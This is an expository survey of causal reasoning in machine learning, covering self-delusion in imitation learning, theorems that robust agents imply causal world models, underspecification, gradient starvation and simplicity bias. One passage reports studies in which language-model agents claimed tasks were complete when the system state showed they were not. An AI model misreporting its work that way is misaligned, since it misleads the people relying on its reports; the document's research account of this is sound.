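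Actions that the policy has stopped trying also go untested. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, action B does so with probability 0.6, and both otherwise give 0. A learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A gives 1 on the first try and B gives 0. A's average then always stays above 0, so the learner never tries B again. On average it gets 0.1 less reward per round than B would give, and its estimate of B's effect stays at 0 instead of 0.6, even though the data contain no confounding. Practical algorithms keep some randomness for this reason, although training that raises reward also tends to make a policy less random.

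The agent also cannot answer some counterfactual questions from its experiments alone. Schulte and Poupart show that even a player who learns from their own shots needs a causal model to judge, after a missed shot, whether a pass would have led to a goal, because the miss is evidence about hidden causes such as the goalkeeper's health.

### Credit for actions that did nothing

When a reward arrives at the end of a long episode, it is unclear which actions led to it. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, credits every action in the episode with the whole reward R. For each action a, it multiplies R by ∇ log π(a), the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

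On average this is correct. If an action has no effect on R, and the agent chose it independently of whatever does, its expected credit is

E[R] × Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = E[R] × ∇ Σₐ π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. In a finite sample, the credit is rarely exactly zero. Take episodes with two yes-or-no choices, both 50:50 at first. A yes to the first choice earns 1 and a no earns 0, while the second choice has no effect. If one parameter, the log-odds of yes, controls each choice, then a yes receives credit of R/2 and a no receives −R/2. Over 100 episodes with a fixed policy, the useful choice collects 25 towards yes, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The useless one collects 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If the episode contained 1,000 useless choices, about five of them would collect more than 10 in one direction or the other.

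Subtracting the average reward from R before assigning credit reduces the noise on the useless choice from 3.5 to 2.5 without changing any average. But once the agent always says yes to the first choice, every episode earns exactly the average, so all updates stop and the useless choice stays wherever the noise has pushed it. The result resembles a superstition, because the agent reliably repeats an action that has no effect on its reward.

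The habit matters more if it lowers the reward. If each yes reduces the reward by 0.01, and the first choice is still random, the average push against the habit takes 10,000 episodes to add up to one standard deviation of the noise. Unlike the confusion between red and left, this error is eventually corrected by more episodes. A learner can also avoid some false credit immediately by ignoring rewards that came before the action, since the action can't have caused them.

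### A model that takes its own guess for evidence

The proof for learners that act doesn't cover a model that learns to predict an expert's actions and then generates actions itself. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that such a model can treat its own action as evidence of what the expert knew. They call this self-delusion. (*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the word differently, for factual errors that a model makes with high confidence.)

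Their minimal example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who always knows which to open. The problem also arises with a fallible expert. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be in either box and the expert opens the right one 90% of the time. The records list which box the expert opened and what was in it, and a sequence model learns them perfectly. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and then, once it sees that the expert has opened box 1, computes in effect

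P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Now suppose the model picks a box at random and gets box 1. It adds this choice to the record and predicts what it will find. The record doesn't show whether the model or the expert made the choice, so the model again gives the prize a probability of 0.9. The correct probability is 0.5, because the model's random choice has nothing to do with where the prize is. Its average loss is 0.47 bits when the expert chooses and 1.74 bits when the model does. A 50:50 prediction would have a loss of 1 bit in both cases. Training on more of the expert's records would only bring the model's prediction closer to 0.9.

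Over many rounds, the delusion also changes what the model does. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays with probability 0.75 and each other arm with probability 0.25. Their expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. If the imitator treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than a given other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the pull pays nothing, that result multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so they still double overall.

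Ortega and colleagues print three runs of this method. In one, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another, it settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and in the third it found the right one. In three runs with the correct treatment, the imitator pulled the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds. These six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

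### Treating the model's own actions as interventions

The remedy is to condition on what the world does and intervene on what the model does. Let θ be what the expert knew. After action a and observation o, the two ways of updating are

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), which produced the 0.9 in the two-box case and the 6 in the slot machine. The model can then learn from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it chose the action.

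Applying this rule requires knowing the causal structure, which the records don't contain. Suppose that opening a box caused the prize to be there with probability 0.9. The expert's records would look the same, but 0.9 would be the correct probability after the model's own pick as well as the expert's. The two-box records therefore fit two causal models equally well, and an imitator has to act on one of them.

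Ortega and colleagues also propose a way to train a network that never represents θ explicitly. The model acts during training, and two kinds of feedback follow:

- For observations, the loss depends on the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. They call this factual teaching. In the two-box game, the model finds the prize behind half of its own picks, so it learns 0.5.
- For actions, the model draws its own action, and the expert then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. They call this counterfactual teaching.

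The scheme needs an expert who is present during training, knows the hidden facts and can say what to do in situations created by the learner's mistakes. It also needs a network flexible enough to learn the right probabilities. An earlier algorithm called DAgger requires the same of the expert, but uses the answers to deal with distribution shift, and it helps less as the learner becomes more accurate. Ortega and colleagues argue that when information is hidden from the learner, the expert's answers remain necessary however much data there is and however good the network is.

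These proofs leave open the case where the learner has only recorded demonstrations. If the model's first action differs from the one in the record, the rest of the record doesn't show what would have followed from its own action. Switching to another record that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the expert in that record may have known something different.

### Retraining on the model's own attempts

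In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that a model can lose the delusion without an expert if it can observe the results of its own attempts. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts knew the whole code, so in the training data the lock always opened after their moves. The model learned to predict success after its own moves too.

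Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled. The divergence between its predicted and actual chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its accuracy at opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. So the retraining corrected the model's expectations about its own actions but left it far short of the experts' knowledge of the code.

They also describe a related error, in which the hidden variable is how good the player is. In a three-round card game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, because most of them play a heart later. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times in three, even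 though it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would play diamonds in the other two rounds.

Retraining the model on its own wins corrects this. Each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond start, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in any finite game with a fixed number of rounds and a win-or-lose reward, provided the starting policy sometimes tries every action. In noughts and crosses, retraining a small model twice raised its average score as first player from 0.71 to 0.83.

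### Self-delusion in language-model agents

A language model that writes an answer word by word is in a similar position to the model that opens boxes. Most of its training text was written by people who knew things they hadn't yet revealed in the text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses at random that a paper's author is called Maxwell. People who name an author usually know the name, so the model treats its guess as established in what it writes next. According to Ortega and colleagues, this effect should be small when the rest of the text already reveals the missing information, and large when the text leaves it ambiguous.

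Recent studies of language-model agents report errors that fit this account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents, studied by Shapira and colleagues, that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed they were not. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), all 14 models tested accepted rumours that no single piece of evidence established, and the failure arose when an agent treated its own interpretation as an observation.

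But self-delusion is only one possible cause of such errors. An agent may report an unfinished task as done because people who write "done" have usually finished, or because its training rewarded confident reports. Okcu and colleagues found that a bad move doesn't always come from a wrong belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends checking the system's state after each action. This should help in any of these cases because it gives the agent an observation that doesn't depend on its own words.

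### Imitating an expert who sees more

Some demonstrations have a second hidden cause, which the expert can't see either. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. The expert sets a profit margin using knowledge of seasons and events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the expert doesn't know at the time, then change the actual price. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) applies the same framework to the cloned driver with the brake light, treating the hazard on the road as the hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

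Behaviour cloning fails here because the noise in the current action also affected earlier states and actions, so the cloned policy learns to predict the noise along with the expert's intention. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is simply added to the intended action, and that noise from k steps ago is unrelated to noise now. The history up to k steps ago can then serve as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but has no connection with the current noise. They look for a policy π whose errors average zero given that older history:

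E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

Here aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ is the full history. In practice, one network learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones, and a second network learns to predict the expert's action from the generated histories.

Over T steps, the resulting policy earns at most T²(cεν + 2δ) less than the expert. In the first term, c is the sensitivity to noise, ε is the training error and ν is the weakness of the instrument. In the second, δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal, and more data does not reduce it. The history includes earlier actions, which are the imitator's own once it is deployed. If only the expert's actions reveal what the expert knows, δ is large at the first step, so the guarantee is weak in the same cases where self-delusion is likely.

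Shao and colleagues tested the method in a simulated ticket market and on three simulated walking robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the ticket market, behaviour cloning did little better than acting at random, while their method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method did about as well in the ticket market as one that ignores the seasons. The user has to supply k or an upper limit on it, and generally cannot confirm from the data that the choice is right. Shao and colleagues also warn against using the method in healthcare, where hidden causes rarely just add to the action.

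## Proofs that reliable performance requires a causal model

A learner can fit its data, or earn full reward in training, and still be wrong about causes. It is less clear that a learner that is wrong about causes could perform well under every change of conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) establishes only that some optimal controller always responds to a given state in the same way. That controller could take the same action in every state, so the theorem does not prove that any good controller must model the system it controls, though people often read it that way. Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that cope with interventions.

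### What the theorems state

An agent makes one decision D, perhaps after observing some variables. Its score U depends on D and on part of the environment. Before the decision, a shift changes the environment, and the agent knows which shift it was. The shift can be a local intervention, which replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f ignores all other variables. For example, it might set a variable to a constant or swap yes and no. The shift can also be a mixture, in which each of several local interventions happens with a certain probability.

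Let Σ be the set of all such shifts and π_σ the agent's policy under shift σ. Richens and Everitt prove three things:

- If π_σ is optimal for every σ in Σ, then for almost all tasks these policies determine the causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables that affect U.
- If the agent's regret is at most δ under every σ in Σ, the policies determine an approximate model P′ with |P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ), where pa stands for the values of v's direct causes. The error bound γ(δ) is 0 at δ = 0 and grows linearly while δ is small.
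- Conversely, a model whose probabilities are all within a small ε of the truth is enough to choose policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

"Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem. In one of the exceptions, a variable affects how widely an outcome varies but never the average score, so an agent can ignore it without lowering its score. When δ is above 0, the recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

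Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who has to make good decisions under many known shifts. For example, the doctor may move to a ward where patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

The proofs assume that no single policy is best under every distribution, since such a policy would require no knowledge of the environment. They also assume that the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the score. This second assumption holds for classifying a photograph but not for driving a car.

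### Reading a causal model off one guess

The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the 100-case table of A and B, the model A → B implies P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.75, while B → A and a hidden common cause both imply 0.5. Call this probability p. Someone sets A to 1, and an agent scores 1 for guessing B correctly and 0 otherwise. With probability q, someone also forces B to 0. The agent knows q but not whether the forcing happened, so for the agent

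P(B = 1) = (1 − q)p

Guessing 1 is better while this is above 1/2, so an optimal agent switches to guessing 0 at

q = 1 − 1/(2p)

If p = 0.75, the agent switches its guess at q = 1/3. If p = 0.5, it switches at q = 0, so any chance of forcing makes it guess 0. An experimenter can raise q until the guess changes and then calculate p = 1/(2(1 − q)), without observing B or questioning the agent.

To find out whether A affects B, the experimenter repeats the test with A set to 0. Under A → B, the probability that B is 1 is then 1/3, so the agent guesses 0 from the start. When the experimenter forces B to 1 instead of 0, the agent switches to guessing 1 at q = 1/4. The probability that B is 1 is therefore 0.75 with A set to 1 and 1/3 with A set to 0, so A affects B. If A had no effect, both tests would give 0.5. A different task separates the other two models, B → A and a hidden common cause.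 An agent that has to guess A after do(B = 1) will guess 1 if it acts on B → A, which implies a 0.6 probability that A is 1, and 0 if it acts on the hidden common cause, which implies 0.4.

With more variables, the general proof starts from the variables that affect the score directly and works back through their causes, holding the others fixed.

An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. If its regret is at most δ, the inferred probability lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). For p = 0.75, this means 0.71 to 0.79 if δ = 0.05, and 0.68 to 0.83 if δ = 0.1. At δ = 0.5 the lower end reaches 0.5, and the agent's behaviour no longer rules out the other two models. Conversely, a slightly wrong model causes little regret in this example. An agent that acts on p = 0.7 when the true value is 0.75 switches at 0.29 instead of 0.33, and its regret is never more than 0.07.

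Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. Their simulated agents picked at random between the two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected score between the decisions before any shift, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, against 50% for random guessing. Richens and Everitt didn't train these agents but computed their choices from the true model and added the errors, so the simulation tests how well the method tolerates mistakes, not whether a trained network would perform this well under shifts.

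### From a robust agent to a trained one

The theorems assume a robust agent and don't imply that training will produce one. A network that has seen only the 100-case table has no evidence about whether to switch at 1/3 or at 0. If it switches at 1/3, its inductive bias happened to favour the right model. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent cannot learn a causal model, and so cannot generalise, if the training data don't identify that model.

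They apply their result to classifiers. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and a classifier learns to predict the disease from unlimited labelled records at one hospital. Like the 100-case table, the records fit either causal direction. Without further assumptions, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all shifts in either variable, because a method that did could be used to find the causal direction. Unlabelled records from other hospitals can help. If an intervention on the disease changes how common the symptom is, the disease must be a cause of the symptom.

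The theorem implies that an agent with a seriously wrong causal belief about anything that affects its score must do badly under some shift in Σ. In the guessing task, an agent that always guesses 0 has a regret of 0.5 when someone sets A to 1 and leaves B alone. If nobody ever sets A, this mistake causes no regret. Σ is far larger than any set of conditions that a developer could test, since it includes every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, though less than the full model.

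Even if an agent copes with every intervention, its policy shows only which decision is best for a single score. It is not obvious that this is enough to determine the causal relations among all the variables upstream of the score, including those that neither the agent nor the experimenter can observe. So the claim that such an agent knows what interventions do needs a proof, even though it might seem true by definition.

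The theorem concerns only the agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with access to the policy could work the model out. A printed table with the right guess for each value of q would meet this condition, so the theorem does not show that the agent stores a causal model or reasons with one.

### Shifts that the agent has to notice

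*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that it is unnatural to give the agent the intervention as an input, because real agents have to detect shifts through their senses.

Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires at least the knowledge that the easier one does. An agent that keeps its regret low without being given the shift σ would also do so if it received σ and ignored it, so the theorem would still apply.

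This is correct, but it assumes that such an agent exists. In the guessing task with p = 0.75, an agent with no information about q can do no better than guess 1 a third of the time, which gives a worst-case regret of 1/3. For small δ, the theorem therefore doesn't apply to any agent that lacks this information. A real system would need observations that reveal the shift, and misreading them would add to its regret. A system with a correct causal model can therefore still fail under a shift because it didn't notice the change.

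### Decisions that change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, remove the assumption that the decision leaves the environment alone. In their example, the decision D affects X, and the question is whether X affects Y. With X set to 0, the agent switches when the chance of forcing Y to 1 reaches 2/7, which implies P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7. With X set to 1, the same probability comes out as 0.1, so X affects Y. (They define the score as "D AND Y", but their arithmetic fits a score of 1 for matching D to Y. Under the printed definition, D = 1 would never be the worse choice.)

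The algorithm requires optimal policies, a known score function and advance knowledge of which variables are directly connected to the decision in the graph. It also doesn't recover the probabilities of variables that the decision affects directly. In the example, it recovers the effect of X on Y but not the effect of the decision D on X, which would be especially useful to know when studying an agent.

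The full conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), applies the approach to sequences of decisions in partly observed environments. It also identifies conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

### Agents that can reach many goals

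Another line of proofs replaces shifts in the environment with a variety of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible and each reachable from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to n steps in sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. Its chance of success on each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines the probability P of moving from any state to any other after any action, with an error of at most

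√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Their algorithm estimates probabilities by offering the agent either-or goals and observing which one it pursues. For example, suppose that a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and that an agent will pull it 100 times and must bet on either "more than k openings" or "at most k". A good agent bets on "more than k" when k is 69 or lower and on "at most k" when k is 70 or higher, and this switching point indicates that the probability is near 0.7. The threshold k has the same role as q in the guessing task.

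For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 when n = 10 and 0.024 when n = 1,000. P can be recovered to within 0.07 when n = 1,000 even from an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal one. But for a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0015, which is larger than P itself. A very capable agent's model may therefore give the transition zero probability.

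Richens and colleagues also prove that this argument requires goals with more than one step. If an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy doesn't narrow down any single transition probability. The agent's choice may show that one action is more likely than another to reach a state, but not how likely either is.

They tested a simpler version of the algorithm on agents trained on random exploration of an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the longest goal length at which average regret stayed within 4%. This is better evidence about trained systems than the simulation with 1,000 environments, although the environment was small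 and the agents could see all of it.

Later work relaxes the theorem's conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to environments the agent only partly observes and shows that it also holds for less general agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the worst-case limit on regret with an average one and allows randomized policies. The model recovered in that paper covers interventions but not counterfactuals.

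A model of transitions also contains less information than a full causal model. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp and moves a needle in the same step. The lamp's current may move the needle, or the needle may close the lamp's circuit. An agent that knows how often each button produces each combination of lamp and needle states can plan for any goal that involves them, even if it is wrong about whether the lamp would light if someone moved the needle by hand.

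## Experiments on how gradient descent breaks ties

When two causal explanations fit the training data equally well, training still ends with one set of weights, and those weights imply a prediction about what happens under intervention. No part of the network compares the explanations. The result depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the order in which the network learns features, and when training stops.

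### Starting weights and random seeds

Take the agent whose correct button is always both red and on the left. Let x₁ be 1 for a red button and −1 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 for a button on the left and −1 otherwise. The agent scores each button as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and training pushes the score towards 1 for the correct button and −1 for the wrong one. Any two weights that add up to 1 give exactly these scores.

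Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (0.5, −0.5), they end at (1, 0), which is a pure colour rule. When someone swaps the lamps, the agent that started at (0, 0) scores both buttons 0, and the agent with the colour rule presses the red one.

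D'Amour and colleagues show the same problem with a standard epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the share of people infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair and 5% with the second. If a lockdown halves β, the epidemic with D = 10 keeps growing and the one with D = 2 dies out. When they fitted the model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D, and some equally good fits had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

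To test for underspecification in large networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a spread of only 0.11 percentage points. Such copies can still diverge on stress tests, which change the inputs or conditions in a specific way. The researchers found evidence of underspecification in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

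Their genetics example is the closest to a causal tie. Neighbouring genetic variants correlate so strongly that a variant with no effect can predict a trait about as well as the variant that causes it. The researchers built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection of one variant per cluster of correlated variants. All of them did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that did best on British participants gave little assurance that it would do well on the others. The researchers made the arbitrary choice of variants themselves, but a random seed can have the same effect.

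### Gradient starvation

Other ties break the same way on nearly every run, because one feature is easier to learn. Suppose a classifier distinguishes cows from camels using two numbers. The background takes up most of the picture, so x₁ is 3 for grass and −3 for sand, while x₂ is 1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. All cows in training stand on grass and all camels on sand. The classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability. If p is the probability it gives to the wrong animal, gradient descent on the log loss changes the weights at these rates:

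w₁: 3p  w₂: p  where p = 1/(1 + e^(3w₁ + w₂))

Both weights start at 0, so w₁ is always three times w₂, and the background contributes nine-tenths of the score. Once the score for a cow reaches 5, p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.007, so w₂ grows 75 times more slowly than at the start. After 1,000 steps of size 0.1, w₂ is about 0.7, compared with about 4.6 if the classifier trains on shape alone. For a cow on a blank background, the classifier trained on both features gives "cow" a probability of 0.67, while the one trained on shape alone gives it 0.99.

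This effect is called gradient starvation. The background already explains the examples, so there is little error left from which to learn about shape.

Now suppose one animal in a thousand stands on the wrong background, which turns the exact tie into a near tie. The classifier gets these exceptions badly wrong, so each has p close to 1 and contributes as much to the gradient as a thousand ordinary examples with p = 0.001. Once p on ordinary examples has fallen to about 0.001, w₁ stops growing, and the classifier gradually comes to rely on shape instead. But it classifies the ordinary 99.9% of examples correctly after one step, and the exceptions only after roughly 20,000. A developer who stops training when accuracy seems to have levelled off will therefore get a classifier that relies on the background.

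### Simplicity bias

In that example the two features differ only in scale. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, varied how complicated a rule each feature requires. For a linear feature, a single cut-off separates the two classes. For a "k-slab" feature, the classes alternate in k bands, so a classifier needs k − 1 cut-offs. In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, any one of which predicted the label perfectly.

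Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network relied on by shuffling a feature's values across examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features left both accuracy and confidence unchanged, and the result was the same with 249 slab features. But when the researchers removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

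They got a similar result with pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, when the inputs are a linear feature, a three-slab feature and many irrelevant ones. The first gradient step suggests why, because it changes the weight on each input roughly in proportion to the average of label × input. For the linear feature, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, this average is 1. In the three-slab feature, one class is at 0 and the other is at −1 or 1, so the positive and negative values cancel and the average is 0. The network therefore learns the linear feature first. Once that feature classifies every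 example by a safe margin, the loss used in the proof is exactly zero, so there is no gradient to make the network learn the slab feature.

The bias can persist even when other features fit the data better. In another experiment, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each seven-slab feature predicted it perfectly. Six networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored 94.0 to 94.9% on new examples. Their training accuracy was 98.4 to 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a feature that explained them. An extensive search over training settings did not fix this. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help on these datasets either, because they all failed to use the same features.

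Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their results extend beyond their artificial datasets. Their main experiments covered fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, so they don't establish how strong simplicity bias is in transformers. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that demonstrations of simplicity bias depended on semi-synthetic data because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". It defines the bias rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

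### Predictive features and available features

A network may rely on a feature because it predicts the label well or because it is easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls these properties predictivity and availability, and varies them separately. An earlier theory of gradient starvation by Pezeshki and colleagues combined both in a single measure of a feature's strength.

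Each example in their data had a core feature, which matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature, which matched it 90% of the time or less. They made the shortcut more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. Even an ideal classifier relies somewhat on the shortcut, because it carries some information about the label. They therefore measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance, on a scale from −1 to 1.

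When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the available feature even though it was less predictive. One such network had a bias of 0.53 toward this shortcut. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had little bias, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

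The low bias of linear models is compatible with the cow example, where a linear classifier relied mostly on the background. The features in that example never disagreed at first, so the data could not correct the classifier. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature was wrong at least 10% of the time, which gave the models plenty of exceptions to learn from. Nonlinear networks stayed biased despite these exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' proof about very wide two-layer networks supports this finding, but it relies on several approximations.

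A feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was more predictive. This may be why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

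More recent work suggests that the two properties are harder to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut increased with its correlation with the true label. In the same paper's experiments on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds placed on land or water backgrounds, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly, and the measure could not detect the slower one. A developer who looks only for features that a network learns early could therefore miss some shortcuts.

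### Whether the true causal direction is easier to learn

A bias towards whatever is easy to learn would be useful if true causes were usually easier to learn. Bengio and colleagues found some evidence for this. The correct model, A → B, fitted the original data faster and also adapted faster after a change in conditions. They used the difference in adaptation speed to train a learner that stores its belief in A → B as a single number and updates it after each change. The number started at 0.5 and approached 1 within 500 changes. However, the changes affected only the cause, as in their other experiments.

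Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that this matters because adaptation speed depends mainly on how far a model's parameters have to move. In the 100-case table, distance can be measured as the sum of squared changes in log-odds. If A → B is true and P(A = 1) again rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the correct model has to change only one number, which moves by 1.79 in log-odds, so its distance is 3.2. The model B → A has to change three numbers, and its distance is 6.9. Le Priol and colleagues prove that if the variables have K values each, the wrong model's distance after such a change is always at least K times the correct model's.

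The result can reverse if somebody intervenes on the effect. Suppose they set B to 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of A. The correct model's distance is then 9.6, and the wrong model's is 6.4. For this table, the correct model is closer only if the new probability of B = 1 is between 0.52 and 0.67. In simulations with 20 values per variable, the wrong model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. Its lead was smaller than the correct model's lead after interventions on the cause, so the correct model was still faster on average over an equal mix of both.

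The way Bengio and colleagues generated their data also gave the correct model an advantage. They drew P(A) and each P(B | A) uniformly at random, which tends to make the distribution of B more even than that of A. The observations therefore contained the same hint that Chalupka and colleagues' classifier uses. Le Priol and colleagues repeated the simulations with a sampling method that treats A and B symmetrically. The correct model then had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. With symmetrical sampling, the correct model also cannot complete the first fit faster on average, because swapping A and B gives equally likely data.

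*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) also reports that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other modular models. A clearer difference was that the causal models changed mainly in the modules that the intervention affected.

### A claim about convergence time

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, makes the much stronger claim that training speed can reveal causal direction without any change in conditions. The method rescales X and Y to a variance of 1, then trains one network to predict Y from X and another to predict X from Y. It takes the causal direction to be that of the network whose mean squared error falls below 0.05 first.

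Tamim, an independent researcher, presents a proof that assumes Y = f(X) + noise, where f is nonlinear and one-to-one and the noise is independent of X. In simulations, the method was right in all 30 runs when f was a sine curve, all 30 when it was exponential, and 26 of 30 when it was cubic. Without rescaling, it was right in 6 of the 30 cubic runs. Tamim also reports 96% accuracy on 108 pairs of real variables, compared with 63% for an established method.

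Even if the theorem were right, it wouldn't show that gradient descent can break an exact tie, because data of this kind usually determine the causal direction already, as earlier work on additive noise models showed. The two directions do tie exactly when f is linear and the variables are Gaussian, and in that case the method identified the direction in none of 30 runs.

The proof also has gaps. It relies on the claim that an imperfect reverse network makes errors that correlate with its input, while the forward network's errors become independent of its input as it approaches f. This compares an imperfect reverse network with a perfect forward one. An imperfect forward network also makes errors that correlate with its input, and a perfect reverse network has uncorrelated errors.

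A second step, stated without proof, is that the lowest possible error is higher in the reverse direction. Whether this is true depends on the noise. Suppose X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, f(X) is 1, 2 or 4 respectively, and the noise adds or subtracts 0.4 with equal probability. Y then has six possible values, and each comes from only one value of X, so the reverse network can reach an error of zero. The forward network cannot predict the noise, which makes up 9% of the variance of Y. Its error therefore never falls below 0.09 and so never reaches the threshold of 0.05, and the method picks the wrong direction. The theorem also requires that X can take any value, but spreading X very slightly around 0, 1 and 2 barely changes these figures.

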